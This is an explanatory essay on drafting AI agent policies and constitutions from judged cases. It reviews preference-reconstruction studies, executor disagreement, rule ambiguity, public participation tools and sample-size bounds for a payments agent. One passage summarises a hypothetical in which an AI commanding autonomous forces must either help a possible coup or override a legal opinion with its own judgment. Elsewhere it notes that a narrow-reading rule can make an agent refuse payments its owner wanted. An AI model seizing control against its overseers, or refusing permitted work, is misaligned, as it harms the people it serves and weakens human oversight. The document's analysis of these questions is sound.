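One experiment tested whether principles can convey an unusual preference by reversing a set of ordinary human choices, so that the worse response counted as the preferred one. GPT-4o matched only 27 percent of the reversed choices without a constitution. With constitutions derived from 65 of them, it matched 66 percent of a separate set of reversed choices. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, did no better than chance with the same constitutions. An owner with unusual tastes therefore needs an agent that can follow principles that conflict with its default preferences.

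The experiment closest to the owner's situation used two people, one who had made 9 choices and one who had made 12. The system wrote three principles for each person, which improved its predictions of that person's choices but not the other person's. However, it was tested on the same choices it had used to write the principles. With so few choices and so many candidate principles, some principles would fit by luck.

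The study also tested a fitted model, a reward model fine-tuned on the same choices. It did worse than the principles when data was scarce. This makes sense because a language model can already apply the word "polite", so a few examples are enough to show that somebody values politeness. Findeis and colleagues expect that a fitted model could do better with extensive data, and say it may be preferable when accuracy is critical.

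A principle that predicts someone's choices may still not be their reason for making them. In two large collections of human choices, the principle of preferring the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched people's choices about 57 percent of the time. Presumably nobody wanted excessive length, but they may have wanted detail, and the longer response usually had more of it. Findeis and colleagues warn that several constitutions may explain the same choices equally well.

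### A list of principles doesn't make a decision

Two members of that team also worked on a follow-up study, *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, June 2026), which divides the process into three roles. The *discoverer* proposes principles. The *annotator* takes each principle separately and records which option the principle favors, if it applies. The *executor* turns the principles into a decision.

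It's easy to overlook the executor, because it is often just a language model that reads the whole constitution and picks an option. But suppose the owner's policy consists of three principles:

- Pay for what is necessary to keep something I have chosen.
- Don't let a service lapse because I am asleep.
- Don't spend more than $12 without me.

Two of these principles support paying the $20 for the web address, and one counts against it. The owner's text doesn't specify how to combine them, so the result depends on the executor. It would pay if it took a majority vote, but not if it ranked the principles with the spending limit at the top. A language model could do either, depending on which principle it gives more weight.

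Clifford and colleagues measured how much this matters, using six language models and three collections of human choices between two chatbot responses. In each of the 18 combinations, they gave different executors the same 30 principles and compared their decisions on unseen choices. The language model and the majority vote agreed on 73.4 percent of these choices and made opposite decisions on the rest.

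The researchers then tried to improve the principles with a method called ICAI+. It tests each candidate principle on a small sample and discards those that rarely apply or are often wrong. If a principle does moderately well, a language model rewrites it using examples of where it succeeded and failed. The rewritten principles often include exceptions, such as giving specific details unless the user asked for brevity.

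| Executor | Accuracy with original principles | Accuracy with ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Highest-ranked principle that applies | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Agreement between the language model and the majority vote rose to 78.4 percent, but the language model's accuracy rose by only one point. Both changes are uncertain, since the margins of error were about 4 points for agreement and 2 for accuracy. The majority vote's accuracy rose more and almost matched the language model's. Clifford and colleagues take this as a sign that the language model had been making up for vague principles with its own preferences, so some of its accuracy had come from the model instead of the constitution.

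The poor result for decision trees has a mathematical explanation that also applies to if-then permission policies. To reproduce a majority vote of d principles exactly, where d is odd, a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints, or 16,384 for 29 principles. A tree for a ranked list of 29 principles needs only 59 endpoints. If an owner weighs many small considerations, there may be no if-then policy of readable length that matches their judgment.

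Models also interpret the same principle differently. When two different models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed on which response it favored 72 percent of the time, compared with 80.5 percent for repeated runs of the same model. ICAI+ raised agreement between models only to 73 percent.

The constitution also depends on which model writes it. From the same choices, DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4o mini produced constitutions that predicted unseen choices almost equally well (65.7 and 66.0 percent) but listed different principles. DeepSeek's included showing understanding of the user's concerns and paying attention to relationships, while GPT-4o mini's included inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice about cash flow.

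### What an owner approves by approving a summary

After a review session, the system might show the owner the three principles about paying, lapsing and the $12 limit, and ask "Is this right?" The owner could agree with all three and still not have decided whether the agent should pay for the web address, because what the agent does depends on the executor as well as the text they approved. The owner may also feel that a summary describes them well, even though another model would have written a quite different one from the same verdicts.

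The 73 percent figure isn't an estimate of how often this would happen with payments. The study's choices came from many people with different tastes, and its principles were about things like which response has clearer language. Whether a charge exceeds $12 is much less open to interpretation. Most of the models were also small or old by current standards, and stronger ones may agree more. But if the list doesn't include a ranking, even a model that interprets it perfectly can't get one from it.

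A summary should therefore specify which principle takes priority when two conflict. The system should also show the owner a few decisions by the model that will run the agent, including some in which the principles conflict. If the agent's developer later replaces that model, the new one may apply the same wording differently, so the system should recheck the policy against the owner's saved verdicts, as Botender does after an edit.

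Disagreement between executors also helps identify new questions for the owner. If the agent would pay for the web address under a majority vote but not under a ranked list, the summary has left something out, and the owner can supply it by judging that case. Clifford and colleagues similarly suggest flagging unstable cases so that people can revise the principles.

### Measuring ambiguity and reducing it

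Legal systems have long dealt with rules that reasonable people read differently. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, borrow two of their remedies. A legislature or agency can rewrite an unclear rule, or courts can agree on how to read it.

The researchers measure ambiguity by asking a panel of interpreters whether a response complies with a rule, then calculating the entropy of the answers, using the share who say yes as the probability of a yes. The entropy is 0 if all five members of a panel agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two. This measure is similar to DELTA's disagreement score, which also runs from 0 to 1.

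The researchers adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its Claude models and had a panel of five openly available language models apply them to real chatbot conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

**Rewriting the rule.** The interpreters in this experiment were 12 copies of one model, each told to read rules in a different way. For example, one had to stick to the ordinary meaning of the words, and another had to consider the rule's purpose. A second model rewrote the five rules the interpreters disagreed about most, and the researchers tested the rewritten rules on 5,000 new conversations.

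The best rewrites that kept the original meaning reduced average entropy from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10. The largest drop, from 0.413 to 0.033, came from changing "minimize overall threats to humanity" to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity". A panel of 12 with one dissenter has an entropy of 0.41, so the interpreters mostly agreed even before the rewrite.

**Constraining the interpretation.** The researchers kept the wording of the rules the same and gave all five models on the original panel the same instruction on how to read them. They tried each of the 12 instructions on the five rules that had divided this panel most.

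| Rule | Entropy with no instruction | With the best instruction | With the worst instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Recognize a right to equality and fair treatment | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

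Most instructions reduced disagreement, but much less than rewriting did, and a few slightly increased it. No single instruction was best for every rule. Reading a rule in light of its purpose was among the best for assumptions about the user and among the worst for human control. Instructions and rewriting can't be compared directly, because the experiments used different panels and had no rules in common.

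Rewriting a rule, unlike adding a reading instruction, risks changing its meaning. One rewrite changed a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture into a ban on promoting or condoning it, so a response could now comply by saying nothing. A more drastic rewrite turned "minimize long-term risks for humanity" into an easily checked requirement to include an original song or rhyme that promotes safety.

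Seven people compared the rewrites with the originals. When the rewriting model worked from a prompt alone, most reviewers thought only one of the five rules had kept its meaning. Separately, He and colleagues trained a model to rewrite rules, rewarding it for agreement among the interpreters and, with a smaller weight, for staying close to the original wording. Most reviewers thought the version trained on all five rules preserved the meaning of each. The researchers still caution that more consistent judgments may not match what the rule's author intended.

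The owner could use both remedies. "Unavoidable fees" could become "fees that every customer has to pay for this booking", which rules out the $4 seat fee when a free seat is available. That change needs the owner's approval, since it may not be what they meant. For unclear phrases that nobody has noticed yet, the policy could include an instruction such as "If a permission to spend is unclear, take the narrower reading." This applies to the whole policy, but it will sometimes make the agent refuse a payment the owner would have wanted.

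### Who decides which cases are alike?

Legal philosophers have argued for decades about whether rules or precedents should come first, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) applies their arguments to AI. H.L.A. Hart thought that a rule has a core of clear meaning and a vague fringe, where judges have to make a fresh choice. Ronald Dworkin thought that judges should first find the interpretations that fit past decisions, then choose the one that best serves principles such as justice and fairness.

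Cass Sunstein puts more weight on precedents. People can agree on how to decide a particular case without agreeing on why, which he calls an *incompletely theorized agreement*. Precedents also restrain judges more than broad principles do. In *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld forced sterilization, Justice Holmes relied on a broad principle of public welfare. Sunstein argues that Holmes failed to test that principle against narrower ones that could also have explained the earlier cases.

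Caputo sees a similar advantage for AI. A model told only to be fair fills in the meaning of "fair" from its training data, and its developers can't easily predict the result. A set of fair decisions gives the word a more definite meaning. Likewise, the owner's verdict on the storage renewal is more definite than "use good judgment about renewals".

Reasoning by analogy is difficult because any two cases are alike in countless ways and different in countless others. Hart's example is a father who takes off his hat in church to show his son how to behave. The son can't tell from watching which parts of the action to copy. Sunstein accepts that reasoning by analogy needs a theory of which similarities matter, and that analogies can't supply one by themselves. He replies that general principles are no better, because a judge can bend them to support almost any outcome. Even if that is true,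 it doesn't help anyone choose between two precedents.

An embedding doesn't solve the problem either, because its measure of similarity was designed for texts in general and doesn't reflect what this owner cares about. Chen and Zhang therefore needed a second step, in which a person or a model chose the cases that applied. If a language model chooses, its judgment of what matters replaces the owner's, much as it does when a model acts as executor.

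Courts partly solve this problem by having judges publish their reasons, so later judges can see which facts mattered. An owner who only taps "pay" leaves no such record, so the system should store a reason with each verdict. Suppose the owner approved the storage renewal because they would otherwise have lost the photographs for good. If they can reclaim a lapsed web address for another month, that precedent doesn't apply to renewing it, and the agent can wait until morning and ask. If they instead approved the storage renewal because they never want to lose a service over a small bill, the precedent does apply, provided that $20 still counts as small.

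Caputo suggests combining the approaches by using cases to specify what principles mean. The owner's policy could contain a short rule about renewals, with the storage verdict and its reason attached. The agent would follow the rule and consult the attached case when the rule is unclear. If the case doesn't settle the matter either, the situation would be a good one to include in the next review.

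## Drafting AI constitutions from cases with many people

Suppose twelve households share a building and give a payments agent the card for their repair fund, with the instruction "Pay for emergency repairs." At 11 p.m., a plumber offers to fix a dripping pipe for $300 that night or $120 the next morning. Seven households say the agent should pay for the night visit, and five say it shouldn't.

The vote doesn't show what the residents disagree about. All twelve may prefer to save the $180 but define "emergency" differently, with some counting any leak and others only a flood. A clearer definition would settle that. Or the family living under the pipe may want it fixed at any price, while the families upstairs want to save money. A clearer definition would then only make it clearer who lost, without resolving the conflict. The residents would need a compromise, such as paying for night visits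 only when water is getting into somebody's home.

A company that writes a constitution for an AI model has the same problem with millions of people.

### Voting on principles

Early attempts to involve the public started from principles. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans voted on short statements about how an AI model should behave, and could add their own. The organizers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, and Anthropic trained a model on it.

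The experiment showed that a developer can use public votes to train a model. But people can support the same statement and want different decisions. Nearly everyone would agree that an AI model should protect people's privacy. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an assistant applying that principle should give a user in Toronto who asks for the mayor's phone number the office number but not the personal one. Two people who both voted for privacy could easily disagree about that decision, and their votes wouldn't reveal the disagreement.

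### A library of judged cases

*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed collecting judged cases to use alongside principles, partly so that a model can reason from them as precedents. The paper develops a four-step process for doing this in the domain of legal advice.

1. **Seed cases.** The researchers gathered 33 questions that somebody might ask an AI system, many of them from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile games company that sells user data wants a legal strategy.
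2. **Expert dimensions.** Twenty legal experts met in six online workshops. They looked at each question with five types of reply, which ranged from a refusal to a specific answer or a follow-up question. They explained which replies they would accept and which facts this depended on. For the games company, it mattered whether children played the games and whether advertisers also collected data.
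3. **Generated variations.** GPT-4 rewrote the seed cases along one dimension at a time. In one version of the games case the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect it separately, and in another they share it with the company.
4. **Public judgment.** Members of the public rate how appropriate each type of reply is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. They can also repair generated cases that make no sense.

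Changing one fact at a time helps a group find what it disagrees about. If people agree about the games company until the case is changed so that the advertisers share their data, they disagree about the sharing. The question about harm to others also helps, because a constitution applies to everyone, and someone who would be happy to get a specific legal answer might still expect it to mislead other people.

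Feng and colleagues point out that some cases make weak precedents because they lack key details or because people don't care much about the outcome. It makes sense to leave those out of a library that a model will consult. But a case that evenly and firmly divides the public is also a weak precedent, and drafters need to see it more than any other. *Case Repositories* presents a process with preliminary examples, so it isn't evidence that rules drafted from cases would be better than rules drafted without them.

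### Voting on cases while editing the rules

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2025) did make a comparison in *PolicyCraft*. PolicyCraft, a forerunner of Botender, is a website where members of a group write rules together. For each case, members label what the current rule implies ("allow", "disallow" or "ambiguous") and vote on whether the case *should* be allowed, whatever the rule implies. The site compares the labels with the votes to separate disputes about wording from disputes about what should happen.

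| What the rule implies | How people vote on the case | What PolicyCraft suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Allows or forbids it | Most want the opposite | Edit the rule to match the vote |
| Ambiguous | Most want it allowed, or most want it forbidden | Edit the rule to make the answer clear |
| Any of these | Most are unsure | Nothing yet, because the case needs more discussion |

For the dripping pipe, this would quickly show whether the residents' problem was the word "emergency". But the table has no row for a firmly divided group. PolicyCraft goes by the majority, so it suggests the same edit whether 11 of 20 people reject what the rule implies or all 20 do. It shows the percentages, but the members have to notice a close vote and decide what to do about it.

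The researchers tried PolicyCraft in two university classes, where 68 students wrote rules on using generative AI in their coursework. They randomly split each class into a group that used PolicyCraft and a group that used a baseline version, which had the same tools for writing, editing and discussing rules but no special features for cases. After three days, each group voted on its rules. In the table, a rule is well supported if its upvotes exceeded its downvotes by more than half the number of students in the group.

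| | Class 1, PolicyCraft | Class 1, baseline | Class 2, PolicyCraft | Class 2, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 20 | 22 | 12 | 14 |
| Rules proposed | 19 | 31 | 11 | 19 |
| Well-supported rules | 14 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Share well supported | 74% | 23% | 73% | 37% |

In the second class, the PolicyCraft group produced only one more well-supported rule than the baseline group, but far fewer unpopular ones. PolicyCraft rules needed at least one attached case to reach the final vote, which may have filtered out some unpopular rules. PolicyCraft also had AI assistants that suggested cases and edits, while the baseline had none, so the experiment doesn't show that the cases alone made the difference.

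A specific case prompted about the same share of the students' edits with PolicyCraft (58 percent) as without it (53 percent). But with PolicyCraft, 32 percent of edits addressed a case that somebody else had shared, compared with 19 percent without it. People think of examples anyway, and PolicyCraft seems to have got them to deal with each other's. Its users also found it significantly easier to understand why people agreed or disagreed.

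One draft rule allowed students to brainstorm with AI as long as the ideas "ultimately come from students themselves". A student added a case that the draft would forbid, and most voters wanted to allow it. Another student then rewrote the rule, and the new version later won majority support. A different rule, which would have required students to hand in their chat logs, lost by 13 votes to 4, and a similar rule also failed to win majority support in the baseline group. Students probably understood the chat log rule well enough but didn't want it.

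Outside students who rated the finished rules found no significant difference in quality. Some liked being able to look up whether a particular use was allowed, while others thought the PolicyCraft rules were too detailed to keep track of. One instructor found several rules that should have been merged. These problems come from editing a rule every time somebody thinks of a new case.

### Experts who can try out their own rules

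Experts drafting rules for an AI model also need to know how each rule affects the model's behavior. For *PolicyPad*, Feng, Cheong and colleagues (2025) first spent 15 weeks observing workshops in which nine mental health experts drafted rules for an American AI lab. The experts couldn't see the effects of their draft because they had no model that followed it. One pointed out that a rule that seems good "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize".

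PolicyPad is a shared document connected to a model that follows what the document says. Experts open a sample conversation, see how the model would reply under the current draft, and change the draft if they dislike the reply. They can also rewrite the reply together. A second language model then suggests a rule that would have produced a reply closer to theirs.

The researchers tested PolicyPad with 10 experts in mental health and 12 in law, in eight groups of two to four. Each group drafted for 25 minutes with PolicyPad and 25 minutes with a baseline tool, in varying order. The baseline had the same shared editor and the same kind of model to experiment with, but no built-in sample conversations or checklist for judging the draft. Groups using the baseline could ask for a list of the questions that opened the sample conversations.

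To measure novelty, the researchers compared every statement with existing documents, including OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution. GPT-4.1 did the first pass and two researchers made the final decisions. Of the statements the groups wrote with PolicyPad, 40 (51.9 percent) were new, compared with 10 (18.2 percent) of those they wrote with the baseline.

Several of the new statements came from professional practice. One group of lawyers wanted the model to find out which jurisdiction a user was in before giving a full answer. Another wanted it to explain what people can do but leave advice about what they should do to a lawyer. Mental health experts wanted the model to warn users early that the conversation wasn't confidential.

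However, when experts rated the policies of another group in their field, they found those written with PolicyPad no more agreeable, and no better at covering important considerations, than those written with the baseline. The experts accepted every rule that PolicyPad's language model suggested. The baseline didn't make suggestions, so some of the novelty in PolicyPad's policies may have come from the model instead of the experts.

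Feng and colleagues also noticed that members of a group rarely challenged one another, perhaps out of politeness. If so, agreement among three colleagues is weak evidence that no conflict exists. PolicyCraft partly guards against this by hiding other people's votes on a case until a member has voted, and by keeping the final votes on rules anonymous.

### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey that used cases to revise the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, and none of them had to read the document. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different answers. They ranked four possible replies to each prompt and explained their choices. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec.

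The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent agreement depends on the ranking model as well as the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Model Spec. It might have agreed with the public fairly often even without being given the Model Spec. Testing it without the Model Spec would show how much of the agreement came from the written rules.

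OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want the model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But having a person read every response won't work for a much larger survey. OpenAI also didn't show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have endorsed them.

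The easiest change to trace is in the guidelines on political content, which OpenAI revised after the survey, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). The October 2025 Model Spec allows persuasive political writing for a broad audience but forbids content designed to manipulate particular people or demographic groups. Participants had also favored political content tailored to individuals and erotica for adults, but OpenAI adopted neither at that stage.

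The October version also has guidance on indirect expressions of self-harm and an example in which the assistant criticizes "conversion therapy" as unscientific. Both fit the survey's findings, although OpenAI doesn't credit the survey for them in the document.

The dispute over tailored political content shows a limit of judging cases one at a time. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a 41-year-old father who plans to vote for Candidate X asks the assistant to change his mind. A reply tailored to him seems harmless on its own because he asked for it, but OpenAI notes that anyone could then pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. Survey participants judged single replies and didn't have to consider what would happen if the model gave the same kind of reply to millions of people.

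That is a respectable reason for not simply adopting the majority's verdicts. It also means that OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decision about how to use the evidence participants supplied.

### Cases that teach a rule and cases that test one

Developers also put hard cases in the constitutions they publish. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the Spec includes a small number of examples, often close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior. Most come with a good reply and a bad one.

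In one pair of OpenAI's examples, the assistant should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one meter for a user who asks for it, but refuse a user who says they need the number to buy enough explosives to build one. The answers differ because of the user's stated intention. OpenAI had already decided both cases and uses the examples to teach its decision to readers and models.

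Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude relies more on explaining reasons, but it uses examples in a similar way. In one, an airline instructs Claude not to discuss the weather. The instruction looks odd, but a new employee would guess that the airline wants to avoid seeming to predict delays. The example teaches Claude to follow a strange instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it.

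When a case is meant to teach a rule, the drafters should give the verdict and remove distracting details, as OpenAI tries to do. A group that is still working out its rules should instead hide the verdict, because reviewers who know the expected answer may just repeat it. The group should also keep some details that seem irrelevant, since they may turn out to matter.

A published example can fail as a teaching tool if it is too easy, because it doesn't show where the answer would change. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* argues that many examples in an earlier version of the spec had answers that several considerations all supported.

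OpenAI also uses cases for discovery, and lists edge cases and public confusion among its reasons for revising the text. This work continues after a revision. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false premises, but the conflict over false premises that Xie and colleagues found was in that month's version.

*Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson, 2026), published by the research organization Forethought, offers scenarios for questions that developers have not settled. In one, a general commands an army of autonomous vehicles and drones through an AI system. The general tells the system that foreign agents have compromised the government and orders it to secure the Capitol and the White House. The open question is whether the system should obey.

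Davidson tests the rule that an AI system should refuse illegal orders by adding a memorandum from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch, stating that the order is lawful. The AI system finds the memorandum's reasoning unsound. It must either obey and perhaps help a coup, or refuse and put its own reading of the law above the office's. In another scenario, the order is perfectly legal but would put the whole automated military under the control of a single terminal.

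These are good cases for discovery because each change defeats the rule that seemed to settle the previous version. They are extreme, and people's first reactions to a robot army may not be very reliable. But Davidson thinks such situations could arise within ten years, and it would be better to find out before a real coup that "follow orders", "follow the law" and "don't concentrate power" can't all be obeyed.

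### Writing the disagreement down

Some conflicts will remain after any amount of discussion and redrafting. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording them in the constitution. The proposal is for models that a country builds for its own public, with Denmark as the example. Each provision would have one of three labels.

- **Settled** provisions have no serious objections. Most of the document should be settled, including commitments to human rights.
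- **Contested** provisions divide people who have discussed them in good faith. The constitution contains a main version and at least one minority version, with a record of who supports each and why.
- **Underdetermined** provisions deliberately leave a question open until somebody uses the model in a particular setting. This suits a model that works in several countries with conflicting laws.

For the repair fund, "Never pay for private purchases" would be settled. Whether to pay extra for night visits might be contested. The residents could leave tips underdetermined, because customs differ between trades.

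The document would soon be useless if every disagreement led to a provision being labeled contested, so Beltoft and colleagues set three conditions for the label. The disagreement has to persist after people have the relevant information, belong to a recognizable group rather than a few individuals, and concern values rather than facts. Anyone who wants a provision labeled contested must show that it meets all three. The same committee writes the majority and minority versions, because the minority could easily lose the argument if someone else drafted its version badly.

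A written minority view gives later drafters a ready alternative. It also makes unfairness easier to detect, since anyone can check whether the same group loses every time. But the model still has to act when a contested question comes up. It could describe the range of views, follow the main version unless the setting calls for the minority view, or leave the decision to a person. Beltoft and colleagues leave that choice to the people who train and deploy the model. In the case of the leaking pipe, the default decides whether the plumber comes at night, so having its view on record would do little to help the family downstairs.

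The evidence for the proposal comes from a computer simulation with no human participants. In it, 1,000 citizens propose provisions and a committee of 50 votes on them. Developers hold half the seats, and the simulation assumes they are all honest. Citizens drawn at random fill the rest. Each provision is either harmful or harmless, but committee members aren't told which. Honest members judge this correctly 85 percent of the time, and saboteurs on the committee vote the wrong way 95 percent of the time.

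A run passed if at least 90 percent of the adopted provisions were harmless. When saboteurs tried to insert harmful provisions, at least 95 percent of runs passed if they made up at most 55 percent of citizens. When saboteurs instead flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, that limit on their share of citizens was 80 percent.

Much of this follows from the settings. A harmful proposal wins votes from 15 percent of honest members and 95 percent of saboteurs, so on average it gets the 25 votes it needs once saboteurs hold 22 seats:

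0.15 × 28 + 0.95 × 22 ≈ 25

Saboteurs need 22 of the 50 seats. They can take these from all 50 if citizens hold every seat, but from only 25 if honest developers always hold the other 25. Giving developers three-quarters of the seats made the process almost impossible to corrupt, but then the citizens can't outvote them. The protection also disappears if the developers have interests of their own.

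The simulation tests resistance to sabotage. It can't show whether recording disagreement is a good idea, because it assumes that every provision is in fact either harmful or harmless, and people who contest a provision often disagree about that. It does show a practical risk that the committee will be overloaded. Citizens made 20 proposals a round and the committee could handle only 20 items, which left no time for claims of disagreement. Even with no saboteurs, an average of 465 items were still waiting at the end.

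### Whoever picks the cases sets the agenda

If the building's manager shows the residents ten cases about plumbers, they will write a policy about plumbers and may never discuss whether the fund should pay for the garden. This can happen without anyone rigging a vote, and every resident may feel that they had a fair say.

OpenAI acknowledges that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback. The choice also affects the overall agreement rate. Suppose people agree with a constitution on 95 percent of everyday prompts and 60 percent of political ones. Overall agreement would be 77.5 percent in a survey with equal numbers of each, but 91.5 percent if only one prompt in ten were political. OpenAI deliberately chose subjective topics, so its 80 percent figure may well understate agreement on ordinary requests.

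Organizers influence more than the topics. In *Case Repositories*, the dimensions supplied by experts determine which variations of a case the public sees, and people can rate only the five types of reply that the researchers defined. Beltoft and colleagues note that anyone who designs a procedure for public participation makes choices the public hasn't authorized, and that the same is true of founding any constitution.

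Voting on principles has the same problem, because somebody has to write the first statements and decide which ones to keep. Cases at least make those choices easier to inspect. A resident who reads the manager's ten cases can see that none of them is about the garden, but couldn't tell from a principle such as "Spend the fund responsibly" that the garden had been left out.

The obvious remedy is to let participants add cases, as PolicyCraft and PolicyPad do. The university classes show that people sometimes use this kind of freedom to raise topics the organizers hadn't. Instructors gave students some initial rules about student work, and one class came up with a rule banning instructors from using AI for grading. But Botender's trial showed that most people don't write many cases when a system will do it for them.

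Organizers can draw some of the cases at random from real use and invite groups likely to disagree to nominate others. They can also publish the cases they rejected and record who proposed each one. People should be able to see when one group's cases never reach a vote, just as they can see when a group always loses.

The manager could also measure how much the choice of cases affects the policy by dividing the building's residents at random, giving each half a different set of cases, and comparing the two policies they write. PolicyCraft's experiment can't be used to measure this, because both groups in each class started from the same rules. If the two policies were very different, the residents would know that the cases had strongly influenced what they wrote, and the two halves could exchange cases before anybody voted.

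## How well a few reviewed cases predict unseen ones

Suppose the owner has judged thirty payments, and the agent's policy now matches all thirty verdicts. The owner still doesn't know how often the policy will be wrong about payments they haven't seen.

### A bound for randomly drawn cases

Learning theory answers a simplified version of this question. Suppose the owner's real policy is one of H candidates, the cases come at random from the payments the agent will face, and the owner never gives a wrong verdict. The system keeps every candidate that matches all the verdicts so far.

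Call a candidate bad if it misjudges more than a share e of payments. Its chance of matching the owner on one random case is then less than 1 − e, and its chance of matching on m cases is less than (1 − e)^m. With H candidates, the chance that any bad one survives is at most H times as large. That chance is no more than d once the owner has judged

m = (1/e)(ln H + ln(1/d))

cases. For 1,000 candidates, an error rate of 5 percent and 95 percent confidence, e and d are both 0.05, and m is 20 × (6.9 + 3.0), or about 200 cases.

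Increasing the candidates from a thousand to a million raises the number of cases needed by only 138, to about 336. Cutting the error rate to 1 percent requires many more, about 990 cases for the original thousand candidates.

It's hard to say how many candidate policies to consider for a real owner. If the owner might want "pay", "ask first" or "never" for each of 20 kinds of payment, there are about 3.5 billion possible policies, and the bound is about 500 cases. The bound guarantees enough cases for the worst case, so fewer are often enough. A system that chooses its questions can also need far fewer, as in the search for the $12 limit, although narrow exceptions still take many questions to find.

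The assumption that one candidate is exactly right matters more. If the owner's judgment doesn't fit any of the 1,000 candidates, the system has to compare how often each one is wrong. By a standard bound, it takes about 2,100 random cases to be 95 percent confident that all 1,000 measured error rates are within five percentage points of the true ones. That is about ten times the 200 needed when one candidate is exactly right, and few owners would review even 200.

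### Typical and unusual owners

In practice, a language model doesn't treat all policies as equally likely. Its training data contain plenty of evidence that people who book a train seat want to pay the required fee. If the system gives the owner's policy a starting weight p, the bound becomes

m = (1/e)(ln(1/p) + ln(1/d))

With the same targets as before, an owner needs about 92 cases if their policy starts with a weight of 20 percent, and about 290 if it starts with a weight of one in 100,000. The weights have to be set before the owner gives any verdicts.

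Both owners would get a valid guarantee if they judged enough cases, but neither is likely to. After a dozen verdicts, the agent still relies heavily on what most people want. This works well for the typical owner, but the unusual owner may not notice the agent's wrong assumptions until it makes a payment they would have refused.

In *PRIVACYSIM*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) tested how well language models predict a person's decisions without seeing any of that person's earlier ones. They had models predict how 1,000 participants from five published studies of privacy and AI had each answered up to ten questions about sharing data. In four of the studies, the questions had four or five possible answers, and only an exact match counted as correct. The fifth used a scale from 0 to 100, and the prediction had to fall within 15 points of the person's answer.

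When the models had no personal details, their written reasoning usually assumed an average user. Four commercial models were right 40 percent of the time about people with moderate privacy concerns and moderate experience with AI, and 34 percent of the time about people with strong privacy concerns.

Personal details helped only a little. The best model reached 40.4 percent with information about each person's experience of AI and attitudes to privacy. Larger models and more reasoning made almost no difference. Attitudes alone were often less predictive than experience alone, which the researchers attribute to the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. Telling an agent "I'm careful with money" may therefore help it predict its owner's wishes less than the owner expects.

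A near miss on a five-point scale counted as an error, so these figures understate how well the models would do on yes-or-no questions. The difference between typical and unusual people is the more useful result.

### Why boundary cases can't measure the error rate

The bound applies only to cases drawn at random from the agent's ordinary work. The loop picks edge cases instead, so a score on them can overestimate or underestimate how well the agent handles ordinary work.

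Suppose 5 percent of payments are boundary cases, and a policy gets 40 percent of these wrong but only 0.5 percent of the rest. A review of only boundary cases would show an error rate of about 40 percent, but the overall rate is about 2.5 percent. Another policy might handle every boundary case about fees correctly but mishandle every refund, because nobody generated a case about refunds. If refunds make up 8 percent of the agent's work, the policy's overall error rate is at least 8 percent, even though it got every reviewed case right.

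Statistical corrections for uneven sampling don't work here, because they require every case to have a known, nonzero chance of being chosen. If a system always picks the highest-scoring question, most ordinary payments have no chance of being chosen, and nobody knows how often an invented case would occur.

### A random audit

The remedy is to measure the error rate separately. The system stops changing the policy, draws cases at random from the agent's recent work, and asks the owner to judge them. The owner should answer before seeing what the agent would do, since a proposed answer may sway them.

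If a policy is wrong 5 percent of the time, the chance that it matches the owner on 59 random cases in a row is 0.95^59, or just under 5 percent. So 59 agreements in a row support an error rate below 5 percent at 95 percent confidence. Supporting a rate below 1 percent at the same confidence takes 299 agreements in a row.

This is the earlier bound with a single candidate policy. An audit needs fewer than the 200 cases required for learning because it checks one policy that is already fixed instead of choosing among a thousand. It also doesn't depend on where the policy came from, so it works just as well for a list of rules, a fitted model or an agent that reads the owner's past verdicts.

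An audit can allow for a few disagreements if it is larger:

| Disagreements allowed | Cases needed to support an error rate below 5% | Cases needed to support an error rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The owner has to pick a row before starting. If the owner plans on 59 cases but continues to 93 after finding one disagreement, a policy with a 5 percent error rate gets two chances to pass, and its chance of passing rises from about 5 percent to 7.5 percent.

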